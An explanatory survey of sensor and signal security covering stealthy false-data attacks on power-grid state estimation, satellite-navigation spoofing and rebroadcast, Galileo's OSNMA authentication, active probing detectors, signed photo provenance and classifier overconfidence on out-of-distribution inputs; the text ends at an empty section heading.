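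Those results used a threshold for streets with fairly few signal reflections. Among tall buildings, where reflections cause larger errors, the system needs a higher threshold. With that threshold, the better sensor would have missed the most gradual attack, and the cheaper one would have caught only the least gradual attack. The test value also rose sharply after the attack ended, because the false positions had shifted the system's estimate and the true positions no longer matched it.

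## Which attacks pass the agreement tests, and what can still expose them?

A spoofer can pass a satellite receiver's agreement test by choosing false distances that fit together. An attacker can pass a power grid's test in the same way, by choosing false meter readings that fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter first described this attack on power grids in 2009. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), they worked out which false readings pass the test and how few meters an attacker has to change.

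### False readings that fit together

A power grid's control centre estimates its state from meter readings, and operators use the estimate for decisions such as whether a power station should produce more. The unknowns are mainly voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at one place runs ahead of the voltage at another. In a simplified model, the power flowing along a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

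The equations are like those of a satellite receiver. The readings z equal Hx plus noise, where x contains the unknown angles and H describes how each reading depends on them. The control centre calculates

x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

and W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It suspects bad data if the residuals, z − Hx̂, are too large.

Now suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. Since KH = I,

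new estimate = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residuals = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate is now wrong by c, and the residuals have not changed at all.

Suppose three lines, each with a meter, join stations A, B and C in a triangle. The angle at A is zero, the angles at B and C are x_B and x_C, and one unit of angle difference drives one megawatt. The flow is then x_B from B to A, x_C from C to A, and x_B − x_C from B to C. There are three readings and two unknowns, so the only check is that the first reading minus the second should equal the third. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, the limit on the sum of squared residuals is 10.8, as it was for two altimeters.

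| Readings (MW) | B to A | C to A | B to C | Estimated x_B and x_C | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 50.6 | 19.8 | 30.2 | 50.4 and 20.0 | 0.12 |
| One changed | 62.6 | 19.8 | 30.2 | 58.4 and 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Two changed together | 62.6 | 19.8 | 42.2 | 62.4 and 20.0 | 0.12 |

Adding 12 megawatts to one reading fails the test, but adding 12 to both the first and third readings passes, because the changes (12, 0, 12) are H times (12, 0). If the line from B to A can safely carry only 60 megawatts, the operators would respond to an overload that does not exist. An attacker could hide a real overload in the same way.

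A better test of the same three readings would not help, because the meters would give exactly these readings if the angle at B really were 12 units larger. Power engineers had developed methods for finding several related errors at once, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all use the same residual test to decide whether anything is wrong. They also mention a method by Kosut and others that considers how likely each state of the grid was beforehand. This method can expose an attack that makes the grid look unusual, but it can also reject a genuine anomaly.

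### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know H, which depends on how the lines are connected and on their electrical properties. H changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centres have the current version. The noise that the test tolerates may hide small mistakes in the attacker's version, but it will not hide large ones. In the example, an attacker who did not know that the line from B to C was out of service would report 42 megawatts on it.

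The attacker also has to alter several readings in a coordinated way, either at the meters or later, before the control centre uses the data. Many of the meters are in guarded substations.

An attack can require very few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. In all five, an attacker who could choose the meters needed only 4 to introduce some error into the estimate, because each part of a grid connects directly to only a few others and a change in one angle therefore affects few readings. Putting a specific error into one chosen angle typically took about 10 meters, and always fewer than 40 in the largest grid.

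Attackers who cannot choose which meters they control have a much harder task. With control of a random 30% of the meters, they could construct an undetected attack about 60% of the time in the largest grid and 10% of the time in the second largest.

These simulations used the simplified, linear model of power flow, which becomes inaccurate in large grids, so attacks based on it may have less effect there. Experienced operators may also notice that something is odd. Sandberg and others later found an attack on the full, nonlinear model that requires less knowledge of the grid, although it is meant to falsify only one power flow.

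### How many corrupted sensors can a system tolerate?

So far the control centre has used one set of readings at a time. Readings taken over time contain more information, because the laws of physics link each state of a system to the next. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) considered a linear system in which an attacker controls the same set of up to q sensors throughout and can make them report anything, while the other sensors are exact. They proved that the true state can be recovered if and only if the readings would still determine it after any 2q sensors were removed.

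To see why the number is 2q rather than q, suppose that one sensor may be corrupted and that, without sensors 1 and 2, the remaining sensors cannot distinguish state P from state Q. Sensor 1 reports what it would in state P, and sensor 2 reports what it would in state Q. Either the state is P and sensor 2 is corrupted, or the state is Q and sensor 1 is corrupted. Each explanation requires one corrupted sensor, so no calculation can choose between them. If q sensors may be corrupted, the same argument applies to two groups of q sensors.

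Conversely, for any two rival explanations, at most 2q sensors are wrong under one or the other, and the rest are correct under both. If the rest are enough to determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering from it. Detection requires only that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any q are removed, because the defender only has to rule out the possibility that nothing is wrong. This is why a satellite receiver with four unknowns needs five satellites to detect one fault and six to exclude it. In the grid example, any two meters determine the two angles, but one does not, so the control centre can detect a single false reading but cannot tell which one it is. When one reading changed in the table above, all three residuals were 4.2 megawatts in size, so they did not identify the false reading.

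If every sensor measures the same quantity, the condition becomes the rule that outvoting f faulty sources takes 2f + 1 sources in total. No system can tolerate half or more of its sensors being corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, reach this limit, so a system with 35 sensors could tolerate 17 corrupted ones.

Real systems are not typical in this sense, because engineers design them with a particular structure. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a small power grid with 35 sensors, only one of which measured a generator's rotor angle. The others could not determine the grid's state without it. According to the theorem, this grid cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor unless the rotor sensor is safe, so they exempted that sensor from attack in the simulations.

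It can also take too long to find the corrupted sensors. The most reliable method looks for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain the readings, but the number of possible sets doubles with each sensor added. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the total size of the discrepancies, which a computer can do quickly, instead of the number of sensors with discrepancies. They simulated a power grid 200 times for each number of corrupted sensors. Their method recovered the grid's state in every run with up to 4 corrupted sensors, and in more than 90% of runs with up to 12.

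These figures are probably optimistic because the simulations had no measurement noise and used randomly chosen corrupted sensors. In the largest grid that Liu and colleagues studied, an attacker who controlled random meters needed hundreds of them for a good chance of success, but one who chose the meters well needed only 4.

### When one sensor dominates the estimate

The 2q condition counts all sensors equally, but sensor fusion gives some more weight than others. One false source can make the fused estimate wrong if it has most of the weight, as with the airliner's position.

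In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied software that works out a self-driving car's position from GPS, inertial sensors and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In some stretches of recorded driving, the error from a spoofed GPS position grew exponentially and could exceed 3 metres. The software behaved much as if GPS were its only source of position. Xiao and colleagues explain that this happened when the LiDAR and inertial measurements were both very uncertain.

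A weighted average of GPS and LiDAR measurements becomes more vulnerable to a false GPS shift as the LiDAR's typical error rises. If GPS has a typical error of 0.5 metres and LiDAR one of 0.1 metres, GPS gets 4% of the weight, and a false shift of 1 metre moves the average by 4 centimetres. If the LiDAR's typical error rises to 2 metres, GPS gets 94% of the weight, and the same shift moves the average by 94 centimetres.

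Xiao and colleagues describe a similar result by Nashimoto and others for devices that estimate tilt by combining data from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Spoofing one sensor was enough to change the combined estimate.

Fusion makes many attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false reading affects a vehicle only if it dominates the fused estimate and then survives later stages, such as planning. Attacking several sensors at once is also difficult because different types of inertial sensor usually resonate at different sound frequencies. However, electrical interference that travels through wiring can reach every redundant sensor.

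Fusion therefore does not always bring security. Engineers choose the weights to make the estimate accurate when errors are ordinary, but an attack only has to work when the other sources are at their worst. Capping the weight of GPS would limit the damage but make the estimate less accurate whenever GPS was the best source.

A spoofer may also keep the false position consistent with everything the vehicle checks it against. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that a false route can match both the vehicle's movements and the road map. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) lists methods that use outside references, including mobile-phone and Wi-Fi signals and secured roadside equipment. These references give the vehicle another way to check its position,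 but only where the infrastructure exists.

### Protecting enough meters

If an attacker cannot alter some of the meters, any undetected attack must leave their readings unchanged. In the three-station example, protecting only the meter between B and C is not enough, because an attacker could add 12 megawatts to both other readings without changing the difference between them. Protecting any two meters is enough, because two genuine readings determine both angles.

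In general, a grid needs at least as many protected meters as it has unknowns. Liu and colleagues prove that with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an undetected attack. Their largest grid has 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so at least 300 meters, more than a quarter of the total, need protection if the attacker might control all the others. The protected meters must also be placed so that their readings are enough to determine the grid's state. Protecting fewer meters may still prevent the smallest attacks, which need control of only 4.

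Protection has to cover the meter as well as its messages, because a meter that somebody has tampered with can still sign a false reading.

An attacker can still introduce some error when enough meters are protected, because the residual test tolerates some noise. Suppose the meters between B and A and between C and A are protected, and the attacker controls the third. Ignoring noise, the attacker can change its reading by about 5.7 megawatts before the data fail the test, which shifts each estimated angle by about 1.9 units. Liu and colleagues prove that such a limit always exists when the attacker cannot construct an attack of the form a = Hc. Without enough protected meters, the error could be as large as the attacker wanted.

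### Random control signals against replayed data

An attacker who does not know H may be able to record sensor readings while a plant is running normally, then replay them while interfering with the plant. The replayed readings agree with each other because they were once true, and they look normal if the plant is supposed to be in a steady state.

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed exposing such recordings by having the controller add a small random change to each command and check that the readings show the plant's response. A recording contains responses to earlier random changes, not the current ones.

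For example, suppose that sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 and that the random commands typically move a reading by 0.5. The controller knows the commands, so it can subtract the expected response before it calculates the residual. With live readings, only the noise remains, and the average squared residual is 1. A replayed reading lacks the new response and contains an old one that the controller did not expect, so the average becomes

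1 + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5.

One reading would not reveal the difference, but the average of 72 readings would be three standard deviations above normal. If the random commands were half as strong, the same test would need about 1,150 readings.

Stronger signals therefore expose a replay sooner but disturb the plant more, and the disturbance continues when nobody is attacking. Mo and Sinopoli showed that a designer can guarantee a chosen detection rate at a given rate of false rejections by accepting either a longer delay or poorer control. This is a mathematical result for linear systems whose noise follows a bell curve, not a trial on a working plant.

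This works only if the attacker can't learn the random signal and add the right response to the recording. Methods of this kind often need a trusted sender and receiver, according to *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026). They may also miss attacks that add an error to live readings, like the attack on the power grid, because those readings still contain the plant's response.

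### Probing a drone's sensors

Tian and colleagues propose a more targeted method, published in September 2026. It adds extra control inputs only once some sensors are under suspicion, and chooses them to make false readings stand out:

1. Divide the sensors into those assumed to be secure and those under suspicion.
2. Use the secure sensors and a model of the vehicle to calculate the range of readings that each suspect could give if it were working properly.
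3. For each combination of suspects that might be compromised, calculate the range of readings that an attacker would send.
4. Choose control inputs that push these ranges apart.
5. If a suspect's reading falls outside the range from step 2, treat that sensor as compromised.

The extra inputs make the drone move in a way the attacker did not expect. A working position sensor registers the movement, but the false readings do not show it.

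Tian and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with a satellite receiver, LiDAR, inertial sensors and a barometer. The attacker falsified the satellite and LiDAR readings together and pulled the drone off course without triggering a chi-square test. The probing then exposed both sensors within its five-second limit:

| Strength of attack | Satellite receiver exposed after | LiDAR exposed after |
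|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The weaker attack took longer to expose, and the method almost ran out of time with the LiDAR. The probing could also accelerate the drone by up to 2 metres per second squared along each axis, about 16 times the acceleration needed to fly the planned circle. That may be acceptable in open air but could be dangerous near buildings.

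The result also depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the attacker knows the drone's dynamics, its normal controller and the limit of the chi-square test, but leaves the extra movement out of the false readings. An attacker tracking the real drone might be able to include it. It also assumes that the inertial sensors are secure and report speed with a small error that does not grow, whereas speed estimates from real inertial sensors drift. The method also needs something to trigger the probing. In the simulation, the detector's output looked suspicious as soon as the attack began, even though the attack was designed not to set off the alarm.

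### When is an extra check worth its cost?

A resource-intensive check is most useful when the system is unsure whether a sensor is under attack, rather than when it trusts the sensor least. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) shows this in a simplified model that offers a choice of two sensors for detecting an attack, one of which is more accurate but takes more resources to use.

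Suppose the cheap check gives the right answer 80% of the time and the expensive one 95%, whether or not the suspect sensor is compromised. After each check, the system chooses the more probable verdict:

| Probability beforehand that the sensor is compromised | Wrong verdicts per 100 with the cheap check | Wrong verdicts per 100 with the expensive check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
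| 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 |

When the probability that the sensor is compromised is 98%, neither check could change the verdict, so the system should stop using the sensor. If running a check does a tenth as much harm as a wrong verdict, the check is worth running when that probability is between 15% and 85%.

The expensive sensor exists only in this model. The method Andersson and Dán tested, published in April 2026, probes through the controls instead. It starts with alerts from an existing detector and a map of which sensors affect which parts of the estimate, and uses them to update the probability that each sensor is compromised. It then switches off the sensors for which that probability is too high.

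If a sensor's status is uncertain, the method estimates the state both with and without that sensor. It then chooses a control input for which the two estimates predict different responses, and compares the predictions with what happens next. This works only if the effect of an input depends on the system's state. In a linear system, the input would change both predictions equally, so it would not help distinguish between them.

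Andersson and Dán simulated a cart balancing a pole, with a wheel sensor, a camera and inertial sensors, and ran each type of attack 50 times. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in every run with every existing method they compared. The new method failed much less often, and without an attack it controlled the cart as well as the others did.

A version that never probed also did much better than the existing methods, so much of the improvement came without probing. Probing helped most when the attacker switched between sensors or attacked two at once. For example, when an attack on the wheel sensor ended while one on the inertial sensors continued, probing cleared the wheel sensor sooner.

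Andersson and Dán used an optimisation program to set the rule for when to probe. When they tuned it on simulated attacks, the resulting rule was to probe only if the probability of compromise was between 50% and 59%. Tuning it on data without attacks led to a rule of never probing, since probing then had a downside and no benefit. A designer without realistic examples of attacks may therefore find it hard to set this rule.

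The simulated attacks were also fairly crude, adding constant errors to the readings. The method relied on the existing detector to raise alerts about them. An attack designed to pass the agreement tests might raise no alerts, and the method would then have little basis for treating a sensor as suspect or starting to probe it. Andersson and Dán leave trials on real drones and ground vehicles to future work.

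## Can a system verify where a signal came from?

An attacker who controls enough readings can make them agree with each other, so a system also needs a way to check where its data came from. Cryptography can establish with near certainty who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but not whether what it says is true.

### From error checks to signatures

The redundancy check that NORAD added in 1980 catches accidental changes, but a forger can calculate a matching remainder for any false message. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender calculates a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. Changing a single bit of the message changes the tag unpredictably, so a forger without the key can only guess. A guess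 at a 40-bit tag has about one chance in a trillion of being right.

The sender and receiver hold the same secret key, so either could have made the authentication tag. Sharing a key works well between one sensor and one computer, but badly for a broadcast. If every satellite receiver held the key, anyone who extracted it from one could forge signals for all the others.

A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and receivers check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Signatures make messages longer and require more computation.

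| Check | Reveals accidental changes? | Reveals forgery? | Identifies the sender? | Shows that the content is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy check | Yes | No | No | No |
| MAC | Yes | Yes | Only as someone who holds the shared key | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Yes | As someone who holds the private key | No |

These guarantees hold only while the keys are safe. Secret keys are hard to protect when the attacker controls the device. A lorry driver who wants to hide illegal working hours, for example, has the recorder in the cab. Public keys need no secrecy, but the receiver must have the right one, because a forger who can replace it with their own will pass every check. The system also needs a way to cancel a stolen key and distribute a new one.

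A tag or signature also stays valid after its first use, so an attacker can record a genuine message and send it again later. A timestamp inside the protected message lets the receiver reject old messages if it has a clock it can trust. A counter that rises with every message exposes repeats without a clock, but it does not show how long a new message was delayed.

### Jamming, spoofing and rebroadcast

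The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) describes jamming, spoofing and meaconing of satellite navigation signals. In meaconing, somebody captures genuine signals and rebroadcasts them. The agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025) notes that rebroadcast is harder to detect because the signals are authentic.

Suppose somebody picks up satellite signals with an antenna on a hill and retransmits them to a ship 10 kilometres away. All the signals reach the ship through that antenna, so the ship's receiver calculates the antenna's position instead of its own. The last 10 kilometres delay every signal by the same 33 microseconds, which the receiver treats as an error in its own clock. The measured distances are consistent with one another, so RAIM detects no fault, and every bit of every message is genuine.

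### How Galileo releases its keys

Each satellite in Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, broadcasts a message with data about its orbit and clock. Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets receivers check that this message came from Galileo. It uses message authentication codes (MACs), which are tags created and checked with the same secret key. Every receiver needs the key to check a tag, but anyone with the key could also forge one, so Galileo publishes each key only after receivers already have the data and the tag.

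The messages come in blocks of 30 seconds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, describe the usual order, which looks like this for data sent at noon:

| Time | The satellite broadcasts | The receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | Orbit and clock data | Stores the data |
| 12:00:30 to 12:01:00 | A tag made from those data with a secret key | Stores the tag |
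| 12:01:00 to 12:01:30 | The key | Checks the key, recalculates the tag and compares |

By 12:01:30 anyone can know the key, but it is too late to forge the noon data with it. Every block also carries new data, a new tag and another key, so the process runs continuously. The delay matters mainly when a receiver starts up, because orbit data stay usable for much longer than a minute.

The receiver must also check that the key came from Galileo. The operators create a chain of keys in advance by starting with a random number and repeatedly applying a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. They then release the keys in the opposite order.

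As a toy version, let the function be "square the number, divide by 77 and keep the remainder". Starting from 50, it gives

50 → 36 → 64 → 15 → 71.

The last number, 71, is the root key. Galileo publishes it with a digital signature, which the receiver checks with a stored public key. The satellites then release 15, 64, 36 and 50 in turn. The receiver checks 15 by squaring it to get 225 and dividing by 77. The remainder is 71, so 15 belongs to the chain. If the receiver misses 64, it can still check 36 by applying the function twice, which gives 15. A forger who knows 15 has to work backwards to find the next key. Trial and error would succeed with numbers this small, but real keys are far too long for that.

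One signature authenticates a whole chain of keys, and the tags are short. Fernandez Hernandez (2025) argues in the conference presentation *Galileo OSNMA* that this suits satellite links, which carry little data and lose a lot of it. Some Galileo satellites do not transmit OSNMA data, so others broadcast tags for them.

#### Why the receiver needs another clock

The scheme fails if a receiver's clock is slow, because the receiver might accept a tag forged after the key's release, when its own clock shows that the key is still secret. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require the receiver's clock to be accurate to within 15 seconds of Galileo's time. Galileo also broadcasts slower tags, whose keys it releases five minutes later, for receivers with clocks accurate only to within 165 seconds. A receiver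 whose clock may be off by more than that must not use OSNMA.

A battery clock that gains a second a day would use up the fifteen-second allowance in about two weeks. The receiver cannot simply correct that clock from the satellites, because the satellites' time is what it has to check. The guidelines suggest using a secure network connection or another external clock, and warn that even a time calculated from authenticated data is not itself authenticated.

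Wang and colleagues found that two commercial and two research receivers accepted false signals as authentic when the receivers' reference clocks were also wrong, even though nobody had broken the cryptography.

#### What the tag leaves out

A receiver calculates its position from the content of the satellites' messages and the arrival times of their signals, but OSNMA protects only the messages. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states this limit and does not guarantee that a position calculated from authenticated messages is authentic. The signals rebroadcast from the hill would pass because their delay of 33 microseconds is about 450,000 times smaller than the 15 seconds that the clock rule allows.

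OSNMA can also fail without any forgery. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia, according to an abstract in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). Their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but its measurements got worse, and authentication failed for some satellites although there was no spoofing. A system that treated every failure as a forgery would have rejected genuine signals.

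Under the guidelines, the receiver should try to authenticate only data that have already passed an ordinary redundancy check, which removes most messages garbled by noise. Forgery is then a much better explanation for a wrong tag on a complete message than for a tag that never arrived.

### Who uses it, and what comes next

Galileo's operators declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. In *OSNMA success stories and new support tools*, a presentation by the EU's space programme agency, Catalano (2026) counts more than 20 receiver models that support OSNMA. The largest market by far is tachographs, the devices that record lorry and bus drivers' hours, with about 2 million units. Receivers that supply precise time to power grids, telephone networks and banks account for fewer than 20,000 units.

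Regulation explains much of that difference. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Catalano reports that where OSNMA is optional, users worry about power consumption in battery-powered devices, a longer wait for the first authenticated position, and the restriction to Galileo. The operators plan to add tags to authenticate GPS data.

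OSNMA is less ready for use in airliners. A panel of ICAO, the UN's aviation organisation, has endorsed adding it to ICAO's standards, but the proposal still had to go to member states for approval in February 2026. The service definition also rules out safety-critical uses unless certified systems complement OSNMA.

Galileo's next step is to authenticate the arrival time as well, with the Signal Authentication Service (SAS). A receiver times each signal by recognising a known code in it. Normally the code is public, so a spoofer can copy it. European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) describes the alternative, which works roughly as follows:

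1. The satellites broadcast an encrypted code that outsiders cannot predict.
2. The service centre puts pieces of that code on the internet, locked with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet released.
3. The receiver downloads the locked pieces and records the satellites' signals.
4. When a key comes out, the receiver unlocks the matching piece, finds it in the recording and works out when it arrived.

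Receivers do not have to store a secret to use Galileo's civil authentication service. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the encrypted signals for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used the signals to calculate their positions. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says formal validation of the service will follow in 2027.

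SAS should make it much harder to fabricate a signal, but an attacker can still rebroadcast a real one without knowing its encrypted code. The added delay can reveal the rebroadcast, but only to a receiver whose own clock is accurate to microseconds.

### Checking the radio signal itself

Genuine signals also have physical properties that are hard to reproduce in a counterfeit or rebroadcast signal. The European Union's guidelines recommend checking several of these properties alongside OSNMA.

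Power is the easiest to measure. A receiver automatically turns its amplification down when more radio energy comes in. During jamming, the amplification falls and the satellite signals become harder to pick out of the noise. If the amplification falls but the signals remain unusually clear, the extra energy probably comes from counterfeit signals. A spoofer can avoid this pattern by using only slightly more power than the real satellites, but then the receiver may be able to search for and detect the real signals underneath.

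The direction a signal comes from is stronger evidence. Genuine satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one place. With two antennas 10 centimetres apart, a signal that arrives along the line between them travels 10 centimetres further to reach the second antenna. At 60 degrees to that line the difference is 5 centimetres, and at right angles it is zero. Twelve real satellites will produce a range of differences, so twelve signals with the same difference suggest a single transmitter. This check also works against rebroadcast signals, which pass every test of their content. It requires a second antenna, and a spoofer could make the pattern less obvious by using several transmitters in different places.

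#### A clock that was wrong by a millisecond

A receiver's clock can reveal spoofing that doesn't change its reported position. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) analyses recordings from Jammertest, an annual Norwegian exercise in which the authorities broadcast real interference. In one 2024 test, a spoofer pulled a high-precision receiver's time off by about 1.01 milliseconds. The receiver kept reporting that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds or better, although the true error was about 20,000 times as large.

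Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, but the position hardly moved because the spoofer shifted all the satellite signals together, and a receiver treats a shared shift as an error in its own clock. Systems such as power grids and telephone networks may need time to within a microsecond, so the millisecond error was about a thousand times too large for them.

Comparing the satellites with each other did reveal the attack. Normally, the clock errors calculated separately from each satellite agreed to about 22 nanoseconds. An alarm set at 110 nanoseconds would have gone off about 17 minutes into the recording, four minutes before the spoofer had full control. The comparison also flagged a recording of rebroadcast signals, in which the disagreement reached 1,114 nanoseconds.

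That is encouraging, but the method relies on imperfections in the spoofer's signals, and Baweja tried it on only two recorded attacks. At the first alarm, the receiver's time was already wrong by 310 to 3,700 nanoseconds, depending on the calculation. The warning might have come too late for a system that can tolerate only 1,000 nanoseconds of error.

Checking the time only against the receiver's own clock was almost useless here, since that test would have raised an alarm only once the error reached 993 microseconds. The satellite signals continually correct the clock, so a slow enough attack shifts the clock too, much as a slow drift shifts a Kalman filter's estimate. Baweja argues that no such test can limit the error if the attacker can go as slowly as necessary.

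An independent clock solves that problem. In another demonstration at Jammertest 2024, the Norwegian Metrology Service raised the power of a spoofing signal over about 40 minutes, until a map placed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. According to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026), the team measured the effect on timing by comparing the exposed clock with one that received its time by optical fibre from outside the test area.

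### How common is interference, and what have field trials found?

For aircraft, IATA's provisional figure of 57 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025 is the best recent measure. For ships, ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites the monitoring company GPSPatron's count of more than 10,000 vessels affected worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. Catalano mentions hundreds of spoofing events a day along shipping routes in the Baltic and Black Seas and near the Suez Canal and the Strait of Hormuz. Polish researchers recorded more than 84 hours of jamming in the Baltic in 2024, according to heise's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic*.

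These figures count different things, so nobody can add them up or use them to compare ships with aircraft. They also provide little evidence of how well detectors work, because investigators of a real incident seldom know exactly what the attacker transmitted.

Jammertest fills that gap. Its organisers know the position, power and waveform of every transmitter (*Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit*, 2026). The 2025 exercise drew 360 participants from 120 organisations. The transmissions listed in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) include spoofing of GPS alone, Galileo alone and both together. In one test, the organisers raised the spoofing power a millionfold in steps.

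ESA says simple receivers were constantly fooled at the 2026 exercise. The published evidence on authentication is favourable but limited. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA told genuine messages from altered ones at earlier exercises, but it gives no error rates. Airbus used an OSNMA receiver in flight tests at the 2025 exercise, but had not yet analysed the results when it described the tests.

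ESA also supports projects that look for interference using equipment other than the affected receiver. Monitoring stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim helped researchers trace powerful interference across Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system. The Austrian company Dimetor uses satellite receivers on mobile-phone masts, which could map interference over a whole country even when no aircraft are there to report it. The Swiss company onocoy has trained AI to distinguish spoofed signals from real ones across a network of reference stations.

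A German project, JASPER, would put a separate detector in aircraft cockpits, starting with the Airbus A320, to warn pilots of suspected jamming or spoofing. Its developers presented their first results in October 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). The device would not remove the interference or replace the aircraft's own receivers.

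### Signed photographs

Photographs present a similar problem, for example when a program estimates flood damage from pictures people send in. The C2PA standard, developed by a coalition of technology, camera and media companies, attaches a signed history to an image.

A camera that supports signed provenance records first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the picture. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a private key. Editing software can add another signed record that lists the changes. To verify the picture, a program recalculates the hash, tests the signatures and checks whether a trusted organisation issued the signers' certificates. The record can also include a time stamp from an independent service, which helps expose an old flood picture presented as new.

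However, many websites strip these records when they process an image, and screenshots do not preserve them. Most genuine photographs never had such a record, so a missing one is very weak evidence of forgery. If the flood program accepted only signed pictures, it would reject most of the true reports.

A valid record does not prove much about the flood either. The camera will sign a photo of a staged scene, a scale model or a picture on a screen in the same way as a photo of a real flood.

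### Genuine sensors with false readings

Cameras share this limit with every other signed source. If somebody rebroadcast satellite signals from a hill, a receiver elsewhere could report the hill's position as its own and sign it. The faulty data unit on Qantas flight 72 could likewise have signed each false spike it sent.

Authentication therefore does not protect the sensor itself. An attacker who can no longer forge a gyroscope's messages may still disturb the gyroscope with sound, and checks on the messages will not reveal it. Finding such errors still requires comparing the readings with other sensors or with a model of what should be happening.

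Authentication has a clear advantage over those comparisons because its result does not depend on how unusual a reading is. A signed radar report of an unprecedented attack passes as easily as a routine one, whereas a residual test might reject it. But authentication may stop working during such an attack. Jamming is most likely in or near a conflict, and the recordings from Estonia show that it can make genuine messages fail authentication. A system that discarded everything it could not authenticate would then lose true reports when they mattered most.

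## Can a model tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A decision aid can still misclassify a signed photograph from a working camera if its model has no category for what the photograph shows. Researchers call inputs unlike a model's training data "out-of-distribution" (OOD). OOD detectors are meant to flag these inputs, usually by calculating a score from the model's internal values.

### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

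A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes. Suppose one labels objects in drone pictures as lorries, cars or buses. For each picture it calculates one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A classifier trained on lorries, cars and buses has to divide 100% probability among those three classes, even when the picture shows a tent. Training rewards only the features that separate the classes from each other, so if a canvas cover separates lorries from cars and buses, a tent may get a very high lorry probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the similar example of a classifier for cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog as a truck.

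The exponential function in softmax can make a classifier confident even on inputs unlike its training data, because a gap of 5 between two logits makes one class 148 times as probable as the other. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

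Confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so as an input moves far enough in one direction, their logits eventually change at a constant rate. If the lorry logit rises by 2 with each step and the car logit by 1, the gap after ten steps is 10, and the lorry probability is above 99.99%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% in almost every direction.

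The proof does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Some classifiers also do not behave this way. Hein and colleagues show that a network whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities for inputs far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to ordinary networks also prevents the problem. These remedies are for inputs far from the training data, so they do not address a tent that looks like a lorry, which is close to that data.

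### A new object or a dirty lens?

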